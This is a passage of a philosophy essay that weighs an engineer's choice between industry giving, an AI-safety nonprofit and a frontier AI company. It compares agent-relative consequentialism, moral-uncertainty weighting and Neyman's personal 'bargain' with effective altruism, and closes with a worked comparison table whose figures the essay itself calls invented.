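In *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011), Douglas Portmore ranks outcomes by how much reason a person has to want them. He uses two rankings, one based on moral reasons alone and one on all the person's reasons, including self-interest. An act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both. The engineer may therefore keep the present job if the nonprofit ranks higher morally but staying ranks higher once the engineer's own interests count. This view allows much the same freedom as Scheffler's prerogative.

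Critics reply that this makes consequentialism empty. For example, a strict rule against lying becomes a ranking that puts every outcome in which I lie at the bottom. If theorists can translate nearly any moral view this way, calling the result consequentialist rules out almost nothing. Portmore accepts that nearly every plausible theory has a consequentialist counterpart that permits the same acts, but he answers that the two can still differ about why those acts are right. He adds that his version keeps the appealing idea that it is always permissible to bring about what one has most reason to want. Mark Schroeder argued in 2007 that consequentialism's original appeal lay in doing what is best, and that "best relative to me" is a technical phrase that does not inherit that appeal.

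The charge of emptiness applies in practice too, because the engineer must already know how much integrity matters in order to choose *w*, and the ranking doesn't help with that judgment. The ranking is still useful for checking consistency. Someone who passes up the chance to save 300 lives to avoid a minor part in a wrong should be willing to do the same in similar cases. The method also gives up impartiality, and the people whose lives are at stake have no reason to accept the engineer's value of *w*.

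### Weighing moral theories by their probability

The engineer may not know whether complicity matters in itself. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that people should treat such doubts much as they treat doubts about facts. Each moral theory assigns each option a degree of choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing that option if the theory is true. Where the theories share a scale, one weights these values by the probability of each theory and picks the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness.

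Suppose the engineer is 70% confident that only results matter, and on that view the frontier job is better than the nonprofit by 2 units. The engineer gives the other 30% to a view on which taking the frontier job is a serious wrong, worse than the nonprofit by 10 units. The expected difference is

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6,

so the engineer should choose the nonprofit, even though the frontier job is probably the better choice. Following only the most probable theory would ignore a 30% chance of doing serious wrong for a small benefit.

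The 2 and the 10 have to be on the same scale, and nobody knows how to do that. A consequentialist can count in lives, but a theory about complicity gives no way to convert its values into lives. When theories measure how much better one option is than another but share no scale, MacAskill and his co-authors propose rescaling each theory's scores to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. This keeps a theory from gaining influence just by using larger numbers. For theories that only rank the options, they suggest a voting rule that gives an option points for each alternative it beats.

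If the theories do share a scale, one with enormous stakes can outweigh the rest. Suppose the nonprofit job saves 1,650 lives, as in the recalculated version of Hazem's estimate, and the frontier job saves 1.2 times as many, or 330 more. Suppose also that, on a rival theory, joining the frontier company is as bad as letting 30 people die. An engineer who gives consequentialism only a 10% chance of being true should still join, because 0.1 × 330 = 33 lives outweighs 0.9 × 30 = 27. With the 10¹⁵ future people that Greaves mentions, a chance of 1 in 100,000 would be enough. But if a theory forbids complicity no matter how many lives it would save, even a slight belief in that theory rules the job out.

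MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that uncertainty about facts creates the same problem, as in Pascal's mugging, so the problem is not a special objection to their method. That is fair, but the engineer still has no solution. Equalising the variance would prevent the swamping, but it would also ignore the possibility that far more is at stake, as one theory implies.

In 2021, Toby Newberry and Ord developed another proposal, which is to imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain. Delegates who care only about results might accept the nonprofit in return for a promise to keep donating a tenth of the salary. Whichever proposal the engineer adopts, they treat a conviction such as "I will not help to build this" as a hypothesis with a probability. Williams would probably have thought that this already gives up the conviction.

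### Neyman's bargain

In *My bargain with the EA machine*, Neyman (2022) writes about choosing a career near the end of graduate school. He imagines a button that would make him always take the action with the most impact for the rest of his life, even at great personal sacrifice. Many people he knew in effective altruism said they would press it, but he would not because he values enjoying his life for its own sake.

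He plots possible careers on a graph. The horizontal axis shows impact, and the vertical axis shows how good the career is by his own values, which include altruism. The careers form a tilted ellipse. His default, a professorship in a field with little impact, is fairly high but far to the left. "Impactful toil" is at the far right, such as research on AI alignment that leaves him exhausted every day but just short of burnout. The highest point is also to the right of the default, because he cares about impact and enjoys the company of others who do.

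Neyman treats his choice of career as a bargain with the "EA machine", his name for the institutions that steer people into high-impact work. He can offer research in exchange for community, good working conditions and money. He will accept only a career that is better by his own values than the default. Between the career with the most impact and the one that best serves his other values, he can gain impact only by giving up some of those other values, and he does not know which compromise would be fair.

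A commenter suggested drawing lines through outcomes that one would find equally good. At a low quality of life, the line could be nearly flat, meaning that no amount of impact would persuade someone to accept a lower one. At higher levels it could be steeper, meaning that they would trade more quality of life for impact. In *Meditations on careers in AI Safety*, a reader gave similar advice to the quantum-computing researcher, whose research post would have taken him away from his girlfriend. The reader told him to include his own happiness explicitly, and thought he could legitimately turn down the safety job if it would end a happy relationship, even if that job had more direct impact.

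Another commenter criticized the shape of Neyman's graph, pointing out that careers may differ a hundredfold in impact, while friendships and enjoyment vary much less. Someone who trades impact against enjoyment at a fixed rate will then either let impact decide nearly everything or give enjoyment an extremely high weight. Neyman agreed and wondered whether he cared about the logarithm of his impact. But he doubted that he could endorse this, because going from 10 lives saved to 100 would count the same as going from 100 to 1,000, although the second step saves ten times as many people. A third commenter replied that expected impact may vary less than actual impact, since nobody knows in advance which projects will succeed.

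Neyman's later choice does not settle what rate is reasonable, because he had to give up little impact or intellectual interest. After interning for several months at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, he took a full-time job there, and he still worked there in May 2026. He considered himself lucky that the job was near the top of his list for both.

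He had also worried that the bargain would change what he valued, and had listed things he did not want to stop caring about. About a year later, he was still close to his family and still loved puzzles and nature, but he had lost some interest in politics and in doing statistical analysis for fun. He had noticed that he was sometimes unhappy and had moved into a house where people did not talk about impact all the time. He also thought Berkeley's effective altruism community had an unhealthy status hierarchy and might make original thinking harder.

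The method allows for the fact that most people will not sacrifice everything, but it wrongly treats moral objections as preferences that a higher salary or more pleasant colleagues could outweigh. Williams saw the same mistake in counting George's guilt as a drawback of the job.

### The engineer's four options compared

The numbers in this comparison are invented. Good is in researcher-years that would not otherwise have happened. The figures per year for the first three options are rounded from earlier examples, in which the next-best applicant was 70% as good and the nonprofit had an even chance of creating an extra post. The frontier job does about 1.2 times as much good a year as the nonprofit job. The engineer works until the end of 2032, and the four methods use these assumptions:

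- Railton: the engineer has a 10% chance each year of giving up for good, or 15% at the frontier company, where a troubled conscience or a dismissal is more likely. The score is the expected total good.
- Own ranking: the engineer adds 0.5 to that total for doing research in person and subtracts 1 for taking part in the frontier company's work.
- Moral theories: the engineer gives a 60% chance to the view that only the total matters, and 40% to the view that the frontier job is wrong and the other three options are equally acceptable. Both sets of scores have the same variance, and zero is the average option.
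- Neyman's trade: the engineer values one researcher-year as much as one point of quality of life, on a scale of ten, and adds the two together.

| Option | Good per year | Quality of life | Railton | Own ranking | Moral theories | Neyman's trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, give $30,000 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 8.5 |
| Stay, give $150,000 | 0.5 | 7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.26 | 9.3 |
| Nonprofit | 0.65 | 7 | 3.0 | **3.5** | **0.64** | **10.0** |
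| Frontier company | 0.8 | 5 | **3.3** | 2.8 | −0.14 | 8.3 |

All four methods rank the nonprofit above staying in industry, and the larger gift above the smaller one. They differ on the frontier company, which ranks first under Railton's method and last under Neyman's.

Railton's result changes if the yearly chance of leaving the frontier company is 19% instead of 15%, and no existing survey is precise enough to distinguish the two. On the engineer's own ranking, the nonprofit comes first if the objection to the frontier company is worth more than about 0.28 researcher-years, a twelfth of the good that job would do. Neyman's trade favours the nonprofit over a wide range of rates, from about 0.4 to about 7 points of quality of life per researcher-year. Below that range the engineer would stay and give $30,000, and above it the engineer would join the frontier company.

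Under moral uncertainty, the nonprofit is the better choice unless the engineer thinks there is less than about a 10% chance that the frontier job is wrong. But this threshold depends on which options the engineer compares. If they leave out the $30,000 gift, which comes last anyway, the remaining totals are closer together, so equalising the variance magnifies the differences between them and the threshold rises to 24%. An engineer who thinks there is a 20% chance that the job is wrong would therefore switch from the nonprofit to the frontier company after leaving out an option they were never going to take.

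Changing how much good the jobs do can overturn all four results at once. If the frontier job did ten times as much good a year as the nonprofit job, it would rank first under every method. If instead neither employer would create an extra post, the nonprofit job would add only 0.3 researcher-years a year. If the frontier job's figure also fell in the same proportion, staying in industry and giving $150,000 would rank first under every method.
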